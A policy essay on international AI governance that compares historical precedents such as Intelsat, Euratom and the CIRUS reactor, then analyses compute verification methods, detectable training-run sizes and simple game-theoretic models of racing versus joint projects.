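Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. It is the best precedent for starting a joint project on unequal terms and improving them later, and MacAskill models his AI project on it.

The United States could have built a communications satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a quick Cold War success that would win friends in developing countries. Officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

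The negotiations were fast because only a few allies took part and they postponed the hardest questions. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, governments signed interim agreements two years later, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. The Americans kept the UN out, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to stall. The Europeans accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected the American technical lead to be smaller.

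Negotiators estimated each member's share of the costs, and so its votes, from telephone traffic. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists shares of 61.0% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits.) New members would reduce everyone's share but could hold no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

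Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points on top of the vote of the largest member, the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. But for some urgent decisions the requirement dropped after 60 days to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries had, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them.

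The permanent agreement, which opened for signature in August 1971, changed the balance considerably:

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest vote | United States, 61.0% at first and never below about 50.6% | 40% at most for any one governor |
| Votes needed for an important decision | Largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
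| Could the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | Not if all but three governors wanted it |
| Manager | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |

The permanent terms allowed a decision to pass in either of two ways. A governor with 40% of the votes could single-handedly block the first, because the other governors' 60% would not be enough to pass the decision. The second did not depend on the size of each governor's vote. The United States would need three other governors on its side to stop a decision from passing the second way, so it had given up its absolute veto.

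Intelsat's permanent terms took effect on 12 February 1973, later than planned. Members were supposed to aim for permanent terms by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until it was replaced. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required approval from two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half of the shares, so it could have kept the old terms by refusing to sign. Its decision to sign is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a dominant country will keep a promise to share power.

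The United States gave up little by making this concession, however. Forethought points out that American officials cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had made them by 1971. Interim terms that last eight and a half years do little harm when the project is a satellite network for telephone calls. But if a joint AI project developed systems far more capable than people during its interim period, the renegotiation might come too late to matter. Forethought also warns that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

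Intelsat also didn't face much of a verification problem. Members didn't need to know whether a partner was secretly building a better satellite, because the worst a rival network could do was take away customers. The Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it remained small. The armed forces had separate classified satellites, so the most sensitive uses stayed outside the joint project. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that governments can start a project before they agree on fair voting terms, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can start one before they can check for cheating.

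### CERN and Euratom

CERN's founders avoided the question of whether oversight should come first by excluding dangerous work. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Because an accelerator doesn't produce bombs, nobody needed to wait for an inspectorate, and CERN was founded three years before the IAEA.

CERN's founding took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal, at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, to ratification by all twelve founding states. Isidor Rabi, an American physicist, brought the idea to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, in June 1950. Seifert, in an informal history of those years, argues that American officials supported a European laboratory without reactors because it would include West Germany and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the project's limited scope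 was a security measure, but Seifert calls this history a patchwork of inferences, so the motive is uncertain.

A laboratory that trains frontier models can't limit its scope in the same way, because the same general ability makes a model both useful and dangerous. A safety research centre could limit its scope, and few people object to founding one early.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, did have to deal with material for bombs. In March 1957, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its treaty, which covered both joint research and safeguards. Euratom's inspectors could enter civilian plants and examine their records, and the Community formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in them. This is evidence that governments don't always have to choose an order, since they can create a project and its inspectorate together.

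The treaty worked partly because it exempted the most difficult case, material intended for military use. This let France keep working on a bomb, which it tested in February 1960, two years after the treaty came into force. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out national security agencies and their contractors, which other countries would most want to inspect.

Euratom's six members were friendly enough to trust one another's inspectors. Outsiders were less trusting, and the Soviet Union complained that the arrangement amounted to self-inspection. In 1973 Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement that let the agency verify Euratom's findings. China could make a similar complaint about a Western AI project that inspected only its own members.

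### Atoms for Peace and the CIRUS reactor

The nuclear powers soon tried sharing the technology before they had good safeguards. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN an international agency that would help countries use atomic energy peacefully. Britain and the Soviet Union had the bomb by then, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. Eisenhower's programme, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training. Congress changed American law in 1954 to make this easier, and other suppliers competed for the same customers.

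Safeguards came later. The IAEA had no general inspection rules until 1961, and at first these covered only smaller reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, took effect in 1970. By then dozens of countries had reactors and trained staff.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with one of the early reactors, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run, which is why people called it CIRUS. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. The reactor started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had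 kept its promise.

India's CIRUS reactor is the best historical case for the oversight-first view. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped helping India's nuclear program but could not take back the reactor it had supplied, which India ran until 2010. The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales. These helped with later customers but did not affect the plutonium India already had.

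But Canada could have made inspection a condition of supplying this one reactor, without waiting for a global inspectorate. In the 1960s, Canada and the United States did require safeguards on the power reactors they sold to India. A joint AI project could likewise give a country model weights or large amounts of compute only after that country accepted checks on their use, even without a worldwide treaty. This would satisfy some people who want oversight first, but not those who worry about the project's own developers.

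Withholding CIRUS might not have prevented India's test. India had capable physicists, and China's bomb, first tested in 1964, gave it a strong motive. Without the reactor, India would probably have needed more time, though nobody knows how much. Atoms for Peace also helped create the agency that later carried out inspections, because the offer of technology gave countries a reason to join.

### Few cases, and different ones

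Anyone who wants to defend a particular order can find a precedent. Supporters of a joint project have Intelsat, supporters of oversight have CIRUS, and both can quote the Acheson-Lilienthal report, since its proposed authority would have run the dangerous work and inspected everyone else. The differences between the cases matter at least as much as the order:

| Case | Military secrecy | Commercial value at the time | Outside rivals |
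|---|---|---|---|
| Plans of 1946 | Very high | Unclear | The Soviet Union, working on its own bomb |
| CERN | Almost none | Small | Other physics laboratories, which posed no threat |
| Euratom | High, but only in exempted work | Potentially large | Three nuclear powers with more advanced programmes |
| Intelsat | Low for the civilian network | Large | One small Soviet system, from 1971 |
| Atoms for Peace | Falling, as governments published reactor science | Potentially large | Several suppliers seeking customers |

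Frontier AI combines the difficult features. It has great military and commercial value, and several companies in at least two rival countries are developing it. Private companies own most of the technology, whereas in 1946 the American government owned the nuclear plants it was offering to hand over. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences between the two technologies. They add that nuclear activity is easier to verify and that extra nuclear weapons eventually stop mattering much. A country that can survive an attack and retaliate gains little from another thousand bombs, while AI has no obvious point where further progress stops being useful. Secret cheating could therefore give an advantage for longer, which is a reason to want verification earlier than the nuclear powers did.

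Some differences make international agreement on AI easier than agreement on nuclear weapons was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers had more information about each other than they did then, and less directly opposed interests. The first point still seems right, but the second looks more doubtful after the American chip controls and the race that followed.

Studying only the projects that were founded also biases the comparison. Governments managed to found CERN and Intelsat partly because the members already trusted one another enough, while projects that rivals dropped after their first talks left no treaties to study. The successful projects therefore make starting without verification look easier than it is.

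Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1946 talks as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result, and recommend studying how people made decisions more than the outcome. By that standard, the most useful comparison may be between the American officials of 1946 and those of 1964, who both had a large technical lead. Groves and many of his colleagues expected theirs to last for years and saw little reason to bargain it away. The Intelsat negotiators expected theirs to shrink, so they gave up some future votes to get quick agreement on terms they liked. These expectations probably explain part of the difference, though satellites were also much less dangerous than bombs. This is discouraging for an AI agreement now, because the American share of the world's new AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026.

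## Whether a joint project needs verification from the start

The value of a joint project's exclusive mandate depends on how reliably everyone else keeps their promise not to build frontier AI. A government that gives up its own frontier programme while a rival secretly continues one ends up worse off than if it had never joined. Each government will therefore want some way to check on the others before it stops. This is the main argument for having verification in place before a project like MAGIC begins, or at least on the same day.

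Members would have to check on one another as well as on outsiders. A member's intelligence agency could run a secret programme with help from people who had worked at the joint laboratory. Members would also need to watch the project itself, particularly if one country ran it from day to day, because the project's managers could train models that the other members had not approved.

Projects without an exclusive mandate mostly avoid the problem. The seven founders of EFAI, the new European laboratory, promised money and GPU-hours, and each can easily see whether the others have delivered. None of them promised to stop doing anything, which makes compliance easier to check but also means EFAI does nothing to end the race. Goldstein and Salib's American-Chinese laboratory would come without a formal ban on rival projects, but both governments would still want to check for secret ones. Any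 project that is supposed to end the race needs verification, whether or not its treaty contains a ban.

Verification can miss some secret projects as long as even the largest stays too far behind the joint project to matter. Suppose the joint project trains a model with 10²⁸ operations, and nobody could hide a run of more than 10²⁶. If better methods each year cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was, the largest secret project would be about four years behind. That margin is comfortable, but it would disappear quickly if the joint project's methods leaked. It would also shrink whenever the joint project paused for safety, as its supporters want it to be able to do.

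### Relying on a lead or on control of chips

A joint project might manage without verification for a few years if its rivals were far behind or unable to buy enough chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who study AI treaties at the Californian nonprofit MIRI, accept a version of this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They acknowledge that international cooperation may be unnecessary in the short term if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserve the American lead.

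Belfield's plan for an allied partnership relies on the same idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the United States and its allies would have a clear lead because they are the main or only producers of the most advanced chips. If the partnership went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to it first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else for a set period. Countries that cannot get the chips would need little inspection until the partnership's last phase, when it would make agreements with adversaries.

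Belfield also thinks the partnership would make later verification easier. Partners would have to tell one another when a training run was due to start, how long it would last, and what compute and data it would use. They could show some of these records to China as reassurance, whereas a purely national project could hide that a run had begun. This is an advantage of starting with the project, though the records would not cover anything else the United States might be building.

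Both chips and models are hard to secure. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips already supply a large share of China's compute. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, let alone the higher levels needed to stop governments. A thief who copied the leading model would immediately eliminate the lead.

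A large American lead is also a weak reason for a joint project because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, it would let Washington control frontier development simply by regulating American companies. The United States would need allies mainly because they control parts of the chip supply. A Dutch company makes the essential lithography machines, and a Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips. An American lead also would not help those allies find out whether the United States was running a second project outside the joint one.

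China might not wait patiently. Belfield writes that a country unable to win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate or escalate, possibly with cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. He expects an allied project to alarm China less than a purely American one, because having so many partners would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret. That seems right, but a project that cuts China off from chips and leaves verification until last would give it plenty of other reasons to worry.

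A lead is therefore most useful as time to prepare for verification, and some of that preparation is slow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that can securely report or limit their own use, and another 4 years to get enough of them into data centres. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is probably longer than the American lead will last. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip had the required features.

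### What inspectors could check now

Some kinds of verification are much closer to ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country has no large undeclared AI work. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
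- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance independently, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to prepare particular methods, assuming that governments were strongly committed to using them:

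| Method | What it could show | Time needed, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspectors counting chips | Declared chips are where their owners say | Less than 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost any violation, if somebody talks | Less than 1 year |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Less than 1 year |
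| Jointly monitored cameras and gates | Nobody is moving chips in or out | Less than 2 years |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The chips did what their operator reported | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips are doing | 2–5 years |

The verification methods that are ready soonest depend on letting foreigners enter data centres or talk to staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A joint project could therefore have verification from the start, but only in its most intrusive form. Soviet leaders in 1946 regarded that kind of access as a threat in itself.

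#### Counting chips

Inspectors would begin with the data centres each government declared. They would check a random sample of chips against a registry, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings, and inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

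Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres had located only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. An inspectorate could demand sales records, so it would probably do better than a research group that works from building permits and satellite images. If it also tracked all new chips, it would have to search each country for hidden ones only once, when that country joined.

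#### Finding out what the chips are doing

Training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic, so it is hard to tell them apart from outside. In an approach called compute accounting, a data centre's operator shows that its chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little remained for a forbidden training run. The accounts would not balance exactly. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because repeating some calculations saves memory. Inspectors would have to distinguish this ordinary extra computation from a hidden second job.

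They could test the accounts by repeating small samples of the declared work on separate computers. But the samples would include model weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Both sides would therefore have to trust that nobody could steal anything from those computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips without access to code. They could put chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently train a large model together. Data centres could do this with fairly small changes to existing equipment. However, the limits might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and improvements in distributed training could make them ineffective.

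Researchers are also working on devices that attach to existing chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether measuring the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 could help check what an operator has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checks. Both address real gaps, but measurements on one chip and a design on paper are far from a system that could catch a government cheating. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

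#### Building the checks into the chips

Chips that could securely report their own activity would reduce the need for inspectors. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. Physical inspection, export controls and basic power monitoring are usable now. Tamper-resistant meters on chips, cryptographic proof of what a chip was used to train and built-in off-switches still need research and have no working prototypes.

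Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. The H100 can also prove what software it is running, but when Ansari wrote, this worked for only one chip at a time, while a frontier model trains on thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty to halt AI development, also expresses doubt that current chips are secure against governments.

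When Ansari's ratings came out, 17 months after Scher and Thiergart's estimates, most of the difficult methods were still at the research stage. The estimates could still be right, because they describe how long the work would take once somebody funded it. So a government that reads "2–5 years" in a 2024 report should not assume that two of those years have already passed.

#### Asking people

Verification through whistleblowers and interviews needs no new technology. MIRI's drafters would have inspectors interview cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers, since any of them might know about an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. The methods work less well against governments that can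 frighten their employees into silence. They may also become less effective as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project.

People may nevertheless be the best source of information about violations that use few chips. A treaty restricting research into better algorithms, for instance, could not rely on counting hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods that might help enforce such restrictions, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organisations known to do risky research.

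An exclusive mandate, under which nobody outside the joint project may train a large model, would make all these checks somewhat easier. Inspectors would only have to decide whether a large training run is taking place, not whether a particular model is safe. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report made the same point about uranium mines in 1946. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the operator switch it off and check that it stayed off, as MIRI's draft proposes. That would be expensive for hospitals and businesses that rely on those chips, so governments would probably do it rarely.

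### How large a secret project would have to be

The size of the forbidden training run largely determines whether inspectors could find it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 does at 40% of its top speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. It would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 290 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The same calculation for other limits gives:

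| Size of training run | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the limit for MAGIC and in MIRI's draft) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ (MacAskill's limit) | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A site with 10,000 of these chips uses about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more power than that if nobody is hiding them. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is much larger than a building of their size would normally need. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

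The 10-megawatt figure is only a rough guide. It comes from one piece of software that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government works hard to conceal them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

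These numbers are moderately encouraging for a limit of 10²⁶. A site barely large enough for satellites to find would need most of a year to reach the limit, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers time to notice it. A site ten times larger would be much easier to spot but could reach the limit in a month, so inspectors would need to be able to enter it quickly. If the agency took six months to authorise an inspection, they would arrive too late.

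MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to verify, because a thousand chips could break it in a month, in a building that would look ordinary from above. MacAskill's limit is far easier to verify, because breaking it would take 100,000 chips most of a year. The strictest mandates therefore need verification most and are the hardest to verify. Their supporters could reasonably answer that a low limit leaves a margin for error, since a cheat who exceeded it slightly would still be far from the frontier.

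Members would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Satellites could not help enforce that lower limit, so members would have to rely on complete records of where the chips are. This is a good reason to start the registry early, while most of the chips are still in large, visible data centres.

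### Starting the agency and the project together

Several proposals try to avoid the question of order by founding both institutions at once. Belfield's proposal, which the Future of Life Institute funded in 2024, treats them as "two reinforcing institutions". The agency would check for secret training runs elsewhere, which would make it safer to join the project, and access to the project's models would make inspection more attractive.

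Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, go further and put both in one treaty. They wrote it for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. Governments would first agree on general aims, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, starting with public safety. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to the world | Who could build the system |
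|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only the international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safeguards exist |

An agency would set the standards and monitor compliance, while a council of governments would decide the boundaries between tiers. The laboratory could train a system above the licensing limit only if the agency recommended it and the council agreed. A separate body would settle disputes. This division improves on MAGIC, which would combine these roles.

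Under the tiers, the joint laboratory's role also depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be. If safety research goes well and progress is slow, the laboratory might have little to do, and national regulators could handle most systems. If capabilities advance much faster than safety research, the laboratory would take over much of frontier development and might itself have to refrain from building the most powerful models. Governments could therefore sign the treaty without first agreeing on which outcome to expect.

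They would still have to agree on which tier a real model belonged in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear safety, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods are at a very early stage and that much of the technology for monitoring compute needs significant research. At first the agency would probably have to use training compute as a proxy for risk, which brings back the problem of falling thresholds.

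A treaty can create the agency and the joint project on the same day, but the agency might well be ready to work first. Scher and Thiergart think a committed group of governments could start counting chips within a year. Belfield expects even a pilot version of the joint project to wait for the next generation of chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one. Members could build the registry during that wait, and they could agree not to activate the exclusive mandate until inspectors had confirmed each member's declaration. The project would then lose very little time by having verification from the start.

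A more coercive design relies on threats as well as inspections. Under it, a single international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few facilities far from cities. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to shut the facilities down remotely, so a majority could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, a government could attack the facilities with missiles, and their remote location would limit the deaths.

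This would give small countries more protection than a promise from Washington, and it would make the compute inside the facilities easy to monitor. But a threat deters a secret project only if someone knows where the project is, so members would still need to search for hidden chips. The system also could not protect members until they had moved their chips to the facilities. If they relied on off-switches inside the chips, they would have to wait for hardware that nobody has built. The missiles are the least reassuring part, because a government that mistook a harmless pause in reporting for cheating could start a war between nuclear powers. A system that depends on such threats therefore needs better verification than one that doesn't.

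### Building verification tools as the first joint project

Governments could also begin with a joint project that builds no frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a verification team that would work on controls built into chips and look for foreign partners to help set standards. The team would be part of an American effort to build AGI, but its work doesn't require the rest of that effort, so several governments could set it up separately and sooner.

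A joint project could work on the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list, including secure chip designs that anyone can examine, devices for recording network traffic, tamper-proof enclosures, and small computing clusters that rival governments can guard together. They also want teams of experts to try to break each device before a treaty depends on it. Both sides need to take part because each will suspect the other's equipment. If American engineers designed a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials would reasonably wonder whether it was also a spying device.

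The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because Americans disagreed about how accurately they could measure Soviet explosions. In August 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American test. The following month, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The scientists compared readings from distant seismic stations with those from a cable buried close to the explosion. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

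The experiment shows that rivals can work together on measurement while still testing weapons. Neither side had to disarm or explain how its bombs worked. In a similarly limited AI version, engineers could practise on older chips and on models whose weights are already public, so no government or company would have to reveal its best work.

But the experiment came 14 years after the two governments agreed on the limit. They were now trying to make it enforceable, and their relations were improving anyway. They also knew exactly when and where each explosion would happen. Joint work on AI would probably help in the same way with data centres that countries declare, but much less with those they hide.

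Joint work on monitoring devices has its own risks. Engineers who learn how to make a device secure also learn how someone might defeat it, and a government could use the cooperation as an excuse to delay real limits. Still, this is the one joint project that should appeal to people on both sides of the dispute over order, because it needs no exclusive mandate and would shorten the wait for verification that does not require foreign inspectors to live in data centres. It would not slow frontier development, so governments that expect dangerous systems within a year or two would have to start counting chips by hand in the meantime.

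## Which order gives states and companies more reason to join

Neither a joint project nor an oversight body can do much unless the leading countries and companies join it. Each will compare joining with staying out, which for the leader means continuing a race it expects to win. Countries have more reason to join if only members get benefits such as chips, models and a share of the profits, but less if they must accept inspections and lose secrets. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large these effects might have to be.

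### A leader and a follower

Suppose two countries are racing to build a powerful AI system worth 100 points. If there is no catastrophe, the leader gets 80 points on average and the follower 20. But racing makes both careless, so there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 points to the leader and 0.8 × 20 = 16 to the follower.

In a joint project, the two countries would have no rival to beat and could take more care. If that cut the risk to 5%, they would have 95 points to divide on average. The leader would want at least 64 points, or 67.4% of the total. The follower would want at least 16, so it would refuse if the leader took more than 83.2%. Both countries would do better with any split between those limits than by racing.

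MacAskill's plan for a joint project gives the United States 52% of the equity. In this example 52% is worth 49.4 points, so the leader would rather race. It would accept 52% if racing were more dangerous, if a catastrophe were worse than merely losing the prize, or if its own position were weaker:

| Assumption | Leader's payoff from racing | Leader's payoff from 52% of the project | Leader's choice |
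|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 64 | 49.4 | Race |
| Racing carries a 40% risk | 48 | 49.4 | Join |
| A catastrophe costs each country a further 100 points | 44 | 44.4 | Join, just |
| The leader expects only 60 points from the race | 48 | 49.4 | Join |

With the original stakes, the leader changes its mind when the risk of racing passes about 38%. But equity is an imperfect measure of what the United States would get, because a 52% share would also let it make most everyday decisions alone. It might value that control more than a few extra percentage points of profit.

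The leader gives up less under oversight, because it keeps its own AI and its expected 80 points. Suppose inspections cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%, but each country loses 3 points through expense and lost secrecy. The leader gets 0.9 × 80 − 3 = 69 points, 5 more than from racing. The follower gets 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 points, 1 fewer than from racing. The leader could therefore persuade the follower to join with a side payment of between 1 and 5 points.

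The joint project adds 15 points to the total payoff and oversight adds only 4, but the leader may still prefer oversight. Before any side payment, the leader would need 72.6% of the joint project to do as well as it would under oversight.

If the follower cheated by running a secret programme that cut the leader's expected share to 60, the leader would get 0.9 × 60 − 3 = 51 and refuse to join. Imperfect inspections could prevent this. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes that an audit catches a cheating developer 80% of the time. If inspectors caught the follower that often, and early enough to protect the leader's position, the leader would expect 76 points from the prize and a payoff of 65.4, slightly better than racing. The break-even detection rate is about 72%.

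A joint project that bans rival projects needs inspections too. If the inspections also took 3 points from each country, the leader would need 70.5% of the project and the follower 20%. The range of splits that both would accept would shrink from about 16 percentage points to 9.5.

### Where the example is too simple

The example favours the joint project by assuming that it is safer than inspected competition. A slow, badly run project might cut the risk only to 15%, leaving 85 points to divide. The leader would then have to receive between 75.3% and 81.2% of them.

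The two countries also agree about the odds, but real rivals often don't. If each thought it was slightly ahead and expected 70 points, each would value racing at 56. Together they would want 112 points from a joint project worth only 95, so no split could satisfy both. They might also disagree about the danger. A leader that saw only a 5% risk in racing would see no safety benefit in the joint project and would demand the full 80%.

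The prize may be less clear than the example suggests. In an interview for Policy Prompt's *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt*, Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong contrasts AI with the space race, where everyone could tell when somebody had won. He doubts that countries necessarily gain anything by refusing to cooperate on AI. If he is right, the leader has less to lose by sharing. But governments act on what they believe, and the US and Chinese governments both talk about AI as something a country can win.

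The example also leaves out what the project costs, how long negotiations take and whether the leader would keep its promise to share once the AI existed. The last omission matters most for the joint project, because the sacrifice comes before the benefits.

### Where the risk of racing comes from

In several published models, competition itself creates the danger. In the simplest, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

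Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which adds *s* × *e* × ε/μ to its expected payoff. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and being less safe if it wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

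If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake by cutting corners, so a larger gap allows more safety. With μ = 1, meaning that a team could make up the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

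| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

The percentages depend heavily on μ and are not forecasts. But they support part of the case for a joint project, and Armstrong and colleagues do recommend merging teams. The percentages also suggest that the benefits of an alliance are limited. If Western developers merged and left China out, the world might move from the first row to the third, with fewer teams but just as much enmity. Reducing enmity between the two remaining teams would help much more.

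*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a more recent model, looks at how far firms push the frontier before they stop. It also finds that competition leads to excessive risk-taking when a disaster would hurt everyone.

#### Whether inspections could make a race worse

The right-hand column of the table is a problem for inspections, because part of an inspector's job is to tell each country what the others have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that sharing this information is only sometimes a problem. They add luck to the model through a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how reliably the better performer wins. A country that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 10.

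When luck matters a lot, the race is safer if countries know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that are close gain little by cutting corners on safety. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, sharing this information can make the race more dangerous, because close rivals have a strong reason to drop their precautions. The same researchers expect small leads to matter more to who wins as a technology matures and developers learn what works.

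The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was more than 1,000. Honest inspections might have prevented much of that buildup. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik started a race by showing the Americans that their rival was truly ahead in space and close enough to catch. These cases fit the theory, but a few examples chosen by the people who proposed it can't test it very well.

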